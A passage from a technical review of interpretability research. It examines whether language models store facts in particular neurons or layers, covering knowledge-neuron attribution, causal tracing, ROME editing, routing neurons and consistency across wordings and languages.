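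The damage is much more selective than in the updating experiment. But a perplexity of 1,450 means BERT was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,450 equally likely words. The figure probably refers to the hidden answer, in which case BERT could predict few of the birthplaces to begin with. The damage was smallest for citizenship, which BERT had predicted best. Dai and colleagues present both experiments as proofs of concept. They note that they tested only single-word answers and didn't study how knowledge neurons interact.

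### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the layers and token positions that matter most when a model recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, damages the model's information about the subject and tests which internal states can repair the prediction. It uses three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

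1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its internal states.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one recorded state, at one layer and position. The model computes everything after that as usual.

The score of a state, called its indirect effect, is

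p(answer, with noise and the state restored) − p(answer, with noise)

Meng and colleagues ran this experiment on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, completed correctly. Noise lowered the answer's average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoration helped at the end of the prompt, just before the prediction, as they expected, but it also helped at the last token of the subject. Restoring the residual stream at that token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss.

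The residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, so they next restored feedforward and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring feedforward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. In another test, they restored the residual stream but kept the feedforward outputs at that position fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then had no effect, but restoring it at higher layers still did. The information apparently has to pass through feedforward layers in the middle of the model. Fixing the attention outputs instead did not produce this pattern.

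Meng and colleagues restored the feedforward output of ten consecutive layers at a time, because restoring one layer had almost no effect. Each layer has 6,400 neurons, so the 6.6-point effect comes from the combined output of 64,000 neurons. These results don't show which of those layers or neurons were responsible, and the effect could come from ten neurons or from all of them.

The location also differs from the one in BERT, where Dai and colleagues found neurons mostly in the top layers. But they scored neurons only at the blank, so they could not have found any at the subject. Meng and colleagues also tried integrated gradients on the hidden states of GPT-2 XL. The resulting maps were scattered and highlighted neither the subject's last token nor the middle feedforward layers.

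The pattern held in models with up to 20 billion parameters, although attention in the first layers played a more visible part in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Individual prompts sometimes departed from it. When GPT-2 XL predicted where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive word was "Madame", so the prediction may have come from the French title instead of stored information about her. Causal tracing finds what a prediction depends on, which need not be a memorised fact.

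### Writing a new fact into one layer

Based on the traces, Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle feedforward layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds stored properties to it, and that attention in higher layers then copies these properties to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact, and tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that writes new facts into just one of them.

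ROME uses a different idea of memory from the one in which each neuron has its own key and value. The key is the pattern of activations k across all the neurons in a layer, and the value is the layer's whole output Wk, where the columns of the matrix W are the neurons' output vectors. To make an edit, one first averages the activation patterns at the subject's last token after various random openings, which gives a key k\* for the subject. One then searches for an output v\* that makes the model give the new answer without changing much how it completes "The Space Needle is a". Finally, one changes W:

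W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C describes which neurons tend to be active together on Wikipedia text. The new matrix turns k\* into exactly v\*, and using C keeps the changes in output for other patterns as small as possible overall.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, C has no effect, and the Space Needle's key is (2, 1). To move the output 5 units towards "Paris", ROME adds 2 units of that direction to the first neuron's output vector and 1 unit to the second's. The output for the Space Needle then moves 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5 units, while the output for another subject with the key (0, 1) moves only 1 unit. The edit affects subjects differently because it uses the pattern across both neurons. In GPT-2 XL, the same formula spreads one fact over the output vectors of a layer's 6,400 neurons.

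Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a set of false statements they built for this purpose. Besides the edited statement, it includes rewordings and prompts about similar subjects that the edit should leave alone. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 statements:

| Edit | New answer beats the old one | Also when reworded | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
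| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary training of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |

ROME was the only tested method that did well in all three columns. The knowledge-neuron edit had little effect. That could happen even if attribution picked the right neurons, because the edit was crude and Dai and colleagues had designed it for BERT.

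When Meng and colleagues varied where they applied ROME, it worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers. Edits carried over to reworded prompts most often when made around layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. They took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there, although Hase and colleagues later found that the best layers to edit often differ from those that tracing picks out. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Editing the model's location for the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle, which fits a memory that the model looks up by subject.

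### Feedforward layers enrich the subject, attention extracts the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how information moves from the subject to the end of the prompt. The study tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

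They began by preventing the last position from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation, in earlier layers lowered it by 35–45%. Some of this effect came from these models' reliance on attention to the first token, whatever it is. When the first token stayed visible, blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 40%.

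Geva and colleagues next examined what information the model has gathered at the subject's last token before attention extracts it. They applied vocabulary projection to the residual stream there and measured what share of the top 50 tokens also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share, the attributes rate, rose with depth to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They call this buildup of information about the subject enrichment. Zeroing the feedforward outputs of ten consecutive early layers reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs in the same way reduced it by less than 30%.

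The attributes rate measures association, which is looser than knowledge of a fact. Each subject has more than a thousand qualifying words on average. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, the top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Zeroing ten layers can also disrupt every later layer, so some of the 88% drop may be general damage. Zeroing attention had a smaller effect, which makes general damage less likely to explain the whole drop.

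Finally, they looked for the point where the answer appears. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the answer was the top token in the output of at least one attention layer at the last position, compared with 31.3% for feedforward layers. Just before extraction, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent word there.

Attention layers also seem to hold associations. When attention extracted the answer, the weights of some attention head linked a token of the subject to the answer in 30.2% of cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J. For example, one head links "iPod" to "Apple". Geva and colleagues contrast this with the common belief that feedforward layers hold such links.

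Geva and colleagues also looked briefly at single neurons. Among those that contributed most at the subject's last token, one in layer 4 promotes "violin", "opera" and "composer" when the subject is Leonard Bernstein. Another fires for the English footballer Mark Walters and promotes "midfielder", but also "touchdowns" and "rebounds". Both neurons promote words about a topic that could apply to many other people. They chose these examples by hand and did not measure how common such neurons are.

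### Tests on newer models

The GPT results carry over only partly to other models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the tracing and zeroing experiments on 17 models. GPT and Llama models showed the same peak in early feedforward layers. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs had the larger effect. But holding those outputs at their corrupted values had little effect, so the two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Choe and colleagues put more trust in zeroing the outputs entirely, and attention again had the larger effect in that test. Early attention also combines the tokens of a name, so it could matter without storing facts about what the name refers to.

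In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers the subject's representation must pass through before a model can give the answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 facts each. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they passed Merkel's representation through only selected layers and gave the skipped layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers.

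On average, the subject needed no more processing after layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, which agrees with the earlier account that recall finishes early. But nearly every fact needed several layers, and these were often not adjacent. For about 80% of the facts, a second, usually deeper set of layers also worked. It is unclear whether the models ever use these alternatives without intervention. Hochman and colleagues call the view that facts sit in specific feedforward layers "simplistic and misleading". Their method keeps or skips a layer's attention and feedforward parts together, so the results are evidence against storage in one layer but not against storage in feedforward layers generally.

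### From an effect to storage

A neuron stores the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital if its weights supply the link between the two. If an earlier component had already made the link, the neuron would only be passing it on. None of these experiments directly tests whether the neuron makes the link or passes it on, so each needs a further assumption to show that the neuron stores the fact.

| Experiment | What it shows directly | What storage would also require |
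|---|---|---|
| Zeroing knowledge neurons | The answer becomes less likely without them | Earlier layers had not already worked out the answer |
| Editing knowledge neurons | A new word in their output vectors sometimes changes the answer | The old answer was in those vectors before |
| Causal tracing | The answer depends on what middle feedforward layers write at the subject | These layers add the fact themselves and do not just transform their input |
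| ROME | One layer's weights can supply a new fact | Training put the original fact in the same place |
| Zeroing early feedforward layers | Words associated with the subject disappear from its representation | The zeroed layers supply those words, and later layers do not |

Some of the model's weights must link Ireland to Dublin, since the prompt doesn't mention Dublin. The input embeddings probably supply only a small part of such links. In GPT-2 XL, the average embedding of a subject's tokens had an attributes rate of 4%, compared with nearly 50% in the upper layers. Given this gap and the large effect of zeroing feedforward outputs, feedforward layers likely supply many of the associations in GPT models, and attention likely supplies some.

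A layer can store a fact without any single neuron being specific to it, because the fact can be held in a pattern across thousands of neurons. ROME's edits work this way. Of the three original studies, only the one on BERT measured how single neurons affect particular facts. It scored neurons at the blank and found most of the relevant ones in the top layers, so these neurons may act after the model has already retrieved the answer.

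## Do these neurons hold a fact or only help to express it?

A neuron can make an answer more likely without containing anything about the fact. Suppose a model is given "The capital of Ireland is", and before a particular neuron contributes, the logits are 3 for "Dublin", 1 for "London" and 3 for "the". The neuron fires whenever the name of a capital could come next, whatever the country, and adds 2 to the logit of every capital. This raises Dublin's probability from 47% to 79%. Attribution would rank the neuron highly, and zeroing it would undo the rise. But the neuron holds nothing about Ireland, since it raises London's logit as much as Dublin's and leaves the difference between them at 2.

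Scoring Dublin against London, instead of on its own, would expose this neuron, but not one that amplifies whichever capital is already ahead, since that neuron would widen Dublin's lead. To detect the second kind, researchers can check whether "Dublin" is already readable in the residual stream before the neuron acts, and whether the same neuron scores highly for unrelated facts. Neither check is decisive, because a model might store many facts across the same set of neurons. The most direct evidence comes from teaching a model a new fact and finding which weights must change for the model to produce it.

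### An early objection

Soon after Dai and colleagues released their 2021 paper on knowledge neurons in BERT, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether those neurons store facts. He accepted that interfering with a few neurons could disrupt the recall of a fact. But he argued that this doesn't show where the fact is stored, because a working model can be fragile, and that in this case the answer kept much of its probability. Strengthening the neurons also made the answer more likely, which he thought was slightly awkward for the view that they store the fact. Strengthening any neuron with a large gradient on the prompt would make the answer more likely, while the increase should be smaller if the model was already looking up the fact.

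Christiano also doubted that the neurons served only their own fact. Removing them lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%, though they made up only about 0.02% of the model's feedforward neurons. He extrapolated that removing 10% of neurons at that rate would cut the probability of a right answer about fiftyfold. He expected a model trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, to cope much better than that with losing random neurons.

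The researcher who had recommended the paper to Christiano replied that finding even the first 40% of where a fact is stored would be progress, without insisting that Dai and colleagues had done so. One of Christiano's complaints was that he had seen only three hand-picked examples of updated facts, and a later version of the paper added the larger test described above. That test doesn't address his more basic point that the same edit to any active neuron should favour the new answer.

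### Neurons for singular and plural

If attribution detected only stored facts, it should not find similar neurons for patterns that are not facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar. English requires "Carl cures those horses", not "that horses". Niu and colleagues put each of 283 combinations of a noun with "this", "that", "these" or "those" into 1,000 sentences and searched BERT for the neurons behind the correct choice of word.

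The search found one neuron, in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers, for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". It found another, in the eleventh layer, for most of the singular combinations and none of the plural ones. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "both", "several" and "various" less likely, although the search had not used those words. It also made "scattered" less likely, which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but usually appears with plurals. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

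The grammar neurons resembled knowledge neurons. Both kinds were mostly in the top layers. With the same initial settings, the search found an average of 1.9 to 9.8 neurons for each set of grammar sentences and 0.2 to 29 for each factual relation. So a concentrated attribution score is not unique to factual knowledge. This similarity doesn't rule out storage, because a model also has to store what it has learned about plurals somewhere.

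### Edits that rarely change the answer

Changing these neurons greatly altered word probabilities but seldom changed which word the model preferred. In BERT, the edit made "this" about four times as likely and "these" less than half as likely, which shifted the odds between them about ninefold. A shift of that size changes the model's choice only if the right word was originally less than nine times as likely as the wrong one, and the gap was usually larger. In the test where edits had the most effect, the share of sentences in which BERT preferred the right word fell from 100% to 94.8%.

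For facts, Niu and colleagues cite 2023 tests by Yao and colleagues on two datasets. Editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 1.7% and 11.3% of cases in GPT-J, and in 22.5% and 47.9% in T5-XL. Niu and colleagues conclude that the rest of the model determines the final answer. The low rates count against the idea that a handful of neurons holds a whole fact, but they would be equally low if feedforward layers stored each fact across hundreds of neurons.

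### Reversing an edited fact

Niu and colleagues also asked whether a model knows a fact that has been edited into it. If a model has really learned that Canada's capital is Rome, they argue, it should also accept that Rome is the capital of Canada. To test this, they changed the model's answer to "The capital of Canada is" from Ottawa to Rome, then gave it "Rome is the capital of" and checked whether Canada was now more likely than Italy. They made the edits with ROME, which changes a whole layer, and did not test edits to individual knowledge neurons this way.

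A second test used related words. After an edit changed the philosopher Anaxagoras's field of work from philosophy to linguistics, the test checked whether the model was more likely to call him a linguist than a philosopher.

| Test after a ROME edit | Number of facts | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit "Ottawa is the capital of", test the reverse | 234 | 23.7% | 33.4% |
| Edit "The capital of Canada is", test the reverse | 703 | 25.2% | 33.6% |
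| Edit the field of work, test the occupation | 568 | 52.4% | 58.4% |

The edits succeeded at least 96% of the time, but most did not hold under reversal, and only about half carried over to the related word.

The reversal test is stricter than it looks, because a model may store a fact even if it can't reverse it. A telephone directory sorted by name stores everyone's number in the same way, but is nearly useless for finding out whose number one has. An edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada doesn't change the capital of Italy, so the edited model could still reasonably continue "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Facts that models learn by ordinary training often fail to reverse too. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (Nief, Reber and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which models trained on "A is B" did not learn "B is A".

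The synonym results are more informative, but mostly about ROME. When Niu and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for "my toothache", it still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain". ROME ties its edit to the activation pattern of one phrase, so another phrase may not trigger it. The unedited model recommended a dentist for both phrases, which suggests that it had stored the original fact differently from the edit.

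Niu and colleagues conclude that feedforward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. Their disagreement with Dai and colleagues is partly about what "knowledge" means. Niu and colleagues reserve the word for something that still holds when you swap in an equivalent expression, whereas Dai and colleagues required only a link between a subject and an answer.

### Shared neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small

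A neuron that stores the capital of France should have little effect on whether the model recalls the chemical symbol for gold. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, tested this in the last feedforward layer of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. He had already picked out 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons based on how they fire on Wikipedia text. Seven of them are active on more than three-quarters of all tokens. He grouped the other 20 around one neuron that is strongly active on 11.3% of tokens, often fragments of words.

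Balogh then ran integrated gradients on 20 factual prompts and listed the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the group of 27. If all neurons in the layer were equally likely to be listed, the expected number would be 20 × 27/3,072 = 0.18. Eight of the 27 each appeared on 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, although the answers were as different as Paris, Jupiter and Au.

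Zeroing the listed neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose on 17 of the 20 prompts and fell clearly on only one. If the neurons stored the answers, zeroing them should have made the right answers less likely.

Balogh argues that these neurons do routing, in a sense unrelated to the router in a mixture-of-experts model. Earlier layers have already assembled a prediction before the last feedforward layer, and the neurons influence how much that layer changes it. He compares them to highway signs, which direct traffic without containing the destinations. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the residual stream already favours "moon" before the layer. Five of the 27 neurons promote common words such as "the" and "and", ten others suppress wrong candidates, and the remaining 3,000 or so neurons in the layer restore "moon".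 Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. Zeroing the neurons that promote common words would make "moon" more likely.

Balogh also checked whether the layer could produce the answers by itself. He added up the contributions of the neurons outside the group, largest first, and noted where the right token ranked. It reached the top ten on only 18 of 160 prompts. Most of the clear successes were phrases with few possible endings, such as "100 degrees", followed by "C". None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten, and Paris ranked 6,092nd for France. In a smaller test, he copied the listed neurons' activations from a prompt about one country to a prompt about another. This transferred none of the five capitals, though he treats the test as illustrative only.

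### How far the routing result reaches

The comparison with chance exaggerates the overlap because integrated gradients selects influential neurons, and the group of 27 consists largely of neurons that are often active or strongly affect the output. Balogh acknowledges that a comparison with equally influential neurons would give a smaller ratio. The recurrence of the same neurons across unrelated facts is better evidence.

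The rise in probability also needs explaining, because zeroing 20 neurons with positive integrated-gradients scores should usually lower the answer's probability, unless the neurons interact strongly. Balogh's lists may have ranked neurons by the size of their scores regardless of sign, and so included some that lower the answer's probability. If the lists did mix signs, the zeroing test does not test the neurons that Dai and colleagues would have selected, because their cut-off excludes negative scores. It does show that the last layer contains neurons that strongly lower the probability of factual answers. Yu and Ananiadou saw something similar when they zeroed the most active neurons in GPT2-large.

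Dai and colleagues also kept only neurons that recurred across several wordings of a fact. This filter would not remove general-purpose neurons, which score highly on every prompt and therefore on every wording of a fact. But BERT seems to have had few such neurons, since facts with different relations shared almost no neurons. Zeroing the selected neurons in BERT also lowered the right answer's probability instead of raising it. Balogh leaves open whether BERT's neurons store facts or route them.

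Balogh found this group of neurons only in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, with nothing comparable in the 11 earlier layers. Meng and colleagues had placed factual recall in the middle layers, and Balogh accepts that middle feedforward layers can promote correct answers while a prediction is still forming. He argues that the last layer plays a different role because it receives a nearly finished prediction. He expects the final layer of deeper models to have the same structure but has not tested this.

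Balogh also infers that the knowledge reaches the last layer from attention, because the right answers' probability fell only when he removed attention heads, by 1.4 points. Those heads may carry information that earlier feedforward layers added at the subject, as Geva and colleagues found in 2023. His result is therefore compatible with storage in earlier feedforward layers, but not in the last one. *The AI Hippocampus*, a 2026 survey, still presents storage in feedforward layers and storage in attention as rival hypotheses.

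### Teaching a model new facts

Nief and colleagues swapped weights instead of activations to distinguish components that add a fact from those that pass it on. They trained Llama 3, Gemma, GPT-2 XL and Pythia on about 1,000 invented facts about actors appearing together in films. Then they ran the original model with the newly trained weights swapped in for chosen components at chosen token positions. If the model gives the new answer, the swapped weights are enough to supply it, because the other weights come from before the training on that fact.

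Swapping in all the new weights at two places, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, nearly restored the trained model's accuracy. (An answer counted as correct if it was among the five most likely tokens.) Swapping in the new weights everywhere else restored almost nothing. In some cases, one of the two places was enough. So the model could get the new facts in two ways, either by adding the information while reading the name or by recalling it just before answering.

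For the second route, Nief and colleagues tried to separate the facts from the general skill of completing such sentences by training another copy of each model on sentences of the same form in which the actors always appeared in one order. That copy learned the skill, but it did not learn the answers in the opposite order because models do not reverse facts well. They then gave it weights from a model that had seen both orders. In Gemma and Llama 3, swapping in only the feedforward layers and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the model recovered most of the accuracy. Swapping in the rest of the attention weights made little difference.

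This is more direct evidence of storage than any ablation, and it shows that late feedforward layers can do more than routing. It doesn't identify individual neurons, because Nief and colleagues swapped whole matrices. The late recall route was also much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. Facts learned in a short burst of extra training may be stored in different places from facts that appear many times in a model's original training data. Nief and colleagues also tried real articles about 20 recent films, and each route by itself was weaker than with the invented facts.

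Researchers can also put text into weights they choose in advance, so that they know what an attribution method should find. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes two benchmarks that Chang and colleagues published in 2024. One uses text in a known location, and the other removes the neurons a method selects. The methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorised text, but removing those neurons often damaged other memorised texts too.

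### Following facts through training

Researchers can also watch a model acquire facts. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. They tested each fact in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice, and judging a statement true or false. If every format drew on one shared store, a fact the model could already give in one format should also appear in any other format it had learned to handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, the expected fact was missing. In a 32-billion-parameter model, the figure was 50.3%.

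Elhelo and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model encodes the same fact separately for different tasks. But a single store would produce the same pattern if the model had to learn, fact by fact, how to express the stored information in each format. Their test for whether the model could handle a format was also lenient, since the model only had to get a quarter of the facts right. Still, the finding rules out a simple database whose facts become available to every kind of question at once.

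*Time Course MechInterp* (2025), which followed OLMo-7B through 40 training snapshots, also found signs that learning to express a fact takes longer than learning something about it. When the answer was a name, the right name was among the model's likely candidates fairly early, but the model learned to rank it first only later.

The neurons that attribution selects in OLMo-7B keep changing during training. Wang and colleagues found that the overlap between successive lists of these neurons peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and had fallen to 4.9% by step 600,000. If these neurons stored facts permanently, the lists should have become more stable as the model learned. But the lists could also change because training moves facts between neurons, or because neurons with nearly equal scores change places without much changing in the model.

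### Neurons that identify the subject

Some neurons seem to give access to many facts without holding any of them. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to a person, place or organisation. For each of 200 well-known names, they gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and scored every neuron at the last token of the name by

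score = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across the prompts)

after adjusting activations for how the neuron behaves on general prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the names.

The neuron for Barack Obama is in the third layer. When Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3, a measure of the model's recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 names, reversing its neuron this way damaged recall of facts about that name without disrupting the model in general.

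They then replaced the name in each question with the letter X, set the X's internal representation to an average over many names, and switched on one neuron for the missing name. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the five most likely tokens 63.3% of the time. This fell to 1.8% when they didn't switch on the neuron or used one for a different name. The 63.3% is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the activation strength that worked best for each name.

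Removing one neuron can disrupt facts about one person, and activating it can bring them back, but the neuron can't be where those facts are stored. It adds the same direction to the residual stream whether the question is about Obama's wife or his birthplace, so later layers have to supply the different answers. Yona and colleagues describe such neurons as access points to circuits spread over the rest of the model. They found candidate neurons in all seven models they examined, but the effects of changing these neurons were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and much less consistent outside the Qwen family.

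## Is a fact tied to the same few neurons however it is asked?

If a model stores the capital of Ireland in a few neurons, attribution should pick out the same ones for "The capital of Ireland is" and "Ireland's capital city is called", and removing them should make the model get the capital wrong. To test this, researchers compare the neurons that attribution selects across wordings, languages and related facts, and count how many neurons they must change before a model loses a fact.

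### Counting the neurons behind a fact

One way to count the neurons a fact depends on is to zero them in order of attribution score, highest first, until the model's answer changes. Tests by Dai and colleagues and by Yu and Ananiadou suggest that zeroing a handful rarely changes the answer, since answers kept much of their probability without their top few neurons.

The count also depends on how confident the model is. Suppose Dublin leads London by 2 logits, and the three strongest neurons contribute 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 logits to that lead. Zeroing all three changes the answer. If other components had put Dublin 6 logits ahead, zeroing the same three neurons would still leave Dublin well in front. So a high count can mean that a fact is spread across many neurons or just that the model is confident in the answer.

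Redundancy also raises the number of neurons tied to a fact. In *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied "degenerate" knowledge neurons, which are separate sets of neurons that can each express the same fact, although each set may also help express other facts. The term comes from biology, where it describes different parts that can do the same job but also have other jobs.

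To find such sets in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, they first selected a fact's knowledge neurons with a version of integrated gradients. They then grouped these neurons by connection strength and kept the groups that stayed intact over a wide range of cut-offs. Grouping neurons this way simplifies how a transformer works, because neurons in different layers communicate through the residual stream. Finally, they kept only the groups that gave the answer a high enough probability on their own.

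When Chen and colleagues suppressed these groups one after another, the answer's probability fell by less than 20% as long as one group was left, and by about 40–60% once all of them were suppressed. The test partly repeats the selection, since a group was included only if it could express the fact. The answer also kept about half its probability with every group suppressed, so other parts of the model must support it too.

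### Overlap between wordings

Different ways of measuring the overlap between lists of neurons can give very different numbers. Suppose attribution selects neurons A, B and C for one wording of a question, A, D and E for another, and A, B and F for a third. On average, two of these lists share 44% of their neurons. Of the six neurons on the lists, 33% appear more than once, and 17% appear on all three.

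Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, took facts from ParaRel, the collection of reworded prompts that Dai and colleagues had used, and selected neurons separately for each wording of a fact. Their consistency score is the share of these neurons that were selected for more than one wording. They called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold, which they deliberately set very low. The last row of the table is the average over both kinds of fact, calculated from the rows above it.

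| | GPT-2 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent facts, using Dai and colleagues' attribution method | 44% | 60% | 84% |
| Facts that three attribution methods all class as inconsistent | 42% | 55% | 77% |
| Average score of consistent facts | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Average score of inconsistent facts | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Average score of all facts | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

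Even the "consistent" facts have low scores. In Llama 3, only about one in six of their neurons was identified for more than one wording of the question. All three attribution methods are variants of integrated gradients and may share the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, found more overlap in GPT-J. They had GPT-4o reword 1,000 facts from CounterFact, giving five versions of each, and selected an average of 15.3 neurons per prompt. Two versions of the same fact shared 37.3% of their neurons.

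The different measures could explain much of the gap. Suppose each of nine wordings yields ten neurons, three of which are the same every time, while the other seven are unique to that wording. Any two lists then share 30% of their neurons. But the nine lists contain 3 + 9 × 7 = 66 different neurons, and only three appear more than once, so the consistency score is 0.05. A low score is compatible with a small core of neurons that appears for every wording. Dai and colleagues' filter, which kept only neurons that recurred across prompts, was meant to isolate such a core, so their results don't show how much the other neurons varied.

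An overlap of 37.3% is far above chance, since two random lists of 15 neurons would almost never share one. But in BERT, two different facts with the same relation also shared about 30% of their neurons. If facts in GPT-J overlap to a similar degree, most of the 37.3% could come from neurons for the relation, or for the kind of word that fits the answer.

Units larger than neurons were no more consistent across versions of a fact. Huang and colleagues compared the three layers that causal tracing ranked highest for each version and found that they overlapped by 32.7%. Two random choices of three layers from GPT-J's 28 would overlap by 11% on average. Circuits selected with another method overlapped by only 7.2%.

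Huang and colleagues also repeated the zeroing test on GPT-J with a different set of facts. Zeroing the selected neurons lowered the answer's probability for 72.4% of the facts, but zeroing the same number of random neurons lowered it for 82.6%. This result fits poorly with the claim that the selected neurons store the facts. However, the test counts only whether the probability fell, so a tiny drop from zeroing random neurons would count as much as a halving from zeroing the selected ones.

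### Erasing a fact under every wording

The low overlap could simply be noise in the attribution scores. To check this, the *Knowledge Localization* study tested whether erasing the neurons for one wording also removed the answer under other wordings. These are the results for inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, where the first three columns are scores from 0 to 1 and higher is better:

| Neurons erased | Works for the original wording | Works for rewordings | Spares unrelated prompts | Rise in perplexity |
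|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those selected for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Those selected for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those with high, steady scores across wordings | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording had almost no effect on the others. For consistent facts, it worked about equally well on the original wording (0.28) and on rewordings (0.30), so the consistency score gives some indication of whether an edit will carry over to other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording removed more of the inconsistent facts but badly damaged the model.

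Chen and colleagues conclude that for many facts, the selected neurons belong to the query and not to the fact. They call this idea query localization. The last row of their table points to a milder conclusion. To choose those neurons, they rewarded a high average score across wordings and penalised variation:

score = β₁ × (average across wordings) − β₂ × (standard deviation across wordings)

The researchers set the weights β₁ and β₂ as constants. This selection worked nearly as well on rewordings as erasing every selected neuron, with far less damage. That suggests some neurons contribute to a fact under all its wordings, since the selection should have failed otherwise. The original selection probably missed neurons that contribute moderately to every wording, because it applied a cut-off to each wording separately.

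The second part of query localization is that attention helps select the neurons that express the answer. Chen and colleagues lowered or raised the attention weights on the token positions that attention heads weighted most heavily. Lowering them reduced the activations of the neurons for the current wording and made the answer less likely. Neurons for other wordings and random neurons changed much less. Raising the weights had a smaller effect on the answer, which they interpret as a sign that attention had already selected the neurons.

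But a neuron at the end of a prompt receives information about earlier words only through attention. Weakening the strongest attention weights removes some of that information, so neurons that respond to the prompt should become less active whether or not attention selects among stores of knowledge. The experiment shows that these neurons depend on attention for their input, but neurons that only pass on an answer would depend on it too.

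### The same fact in several languages

Asking for a fact in another language changes nearly every token of the prompt, and often the answer too. An earlier study by the same research group found that attribution selected some of the same neurons for the English and Chinese versions of a fact. It used only one prompt per language, so differences in wording could have distorted the comparison.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *One Mind, Many Tongues*, expanded the test to seven languages from four families, with 7,849 facts and more than 170,000 prompts. They scored neurons by integrated gradients, which usually uses a baseline of zero. They argued that a neuron can carry information even when its activation is zero, so they instead built baselines by replacing one token of the prompt at a time with a marker with no particular meaning. They then combined each neuron's scores across wordings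 and languages, accounting for how much the scores varied.

Suppressing or strengthening the neurons that this method selected clearly affected the same fact in several languages, and a single edit could change the answer in all of them. Cao and colleagues call these neurons language-agnostic knowledge neurons. The method looks for neurons that matter in every language, so its success shows that such neurons exist but doesn't show that they make up most of the neurons behind a fact. Some of the selected neurons may be general-purpose neurons, like the ones Balogh found in GPT-2 Small, which would affect a fact in any language.

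### What many prompts have in common

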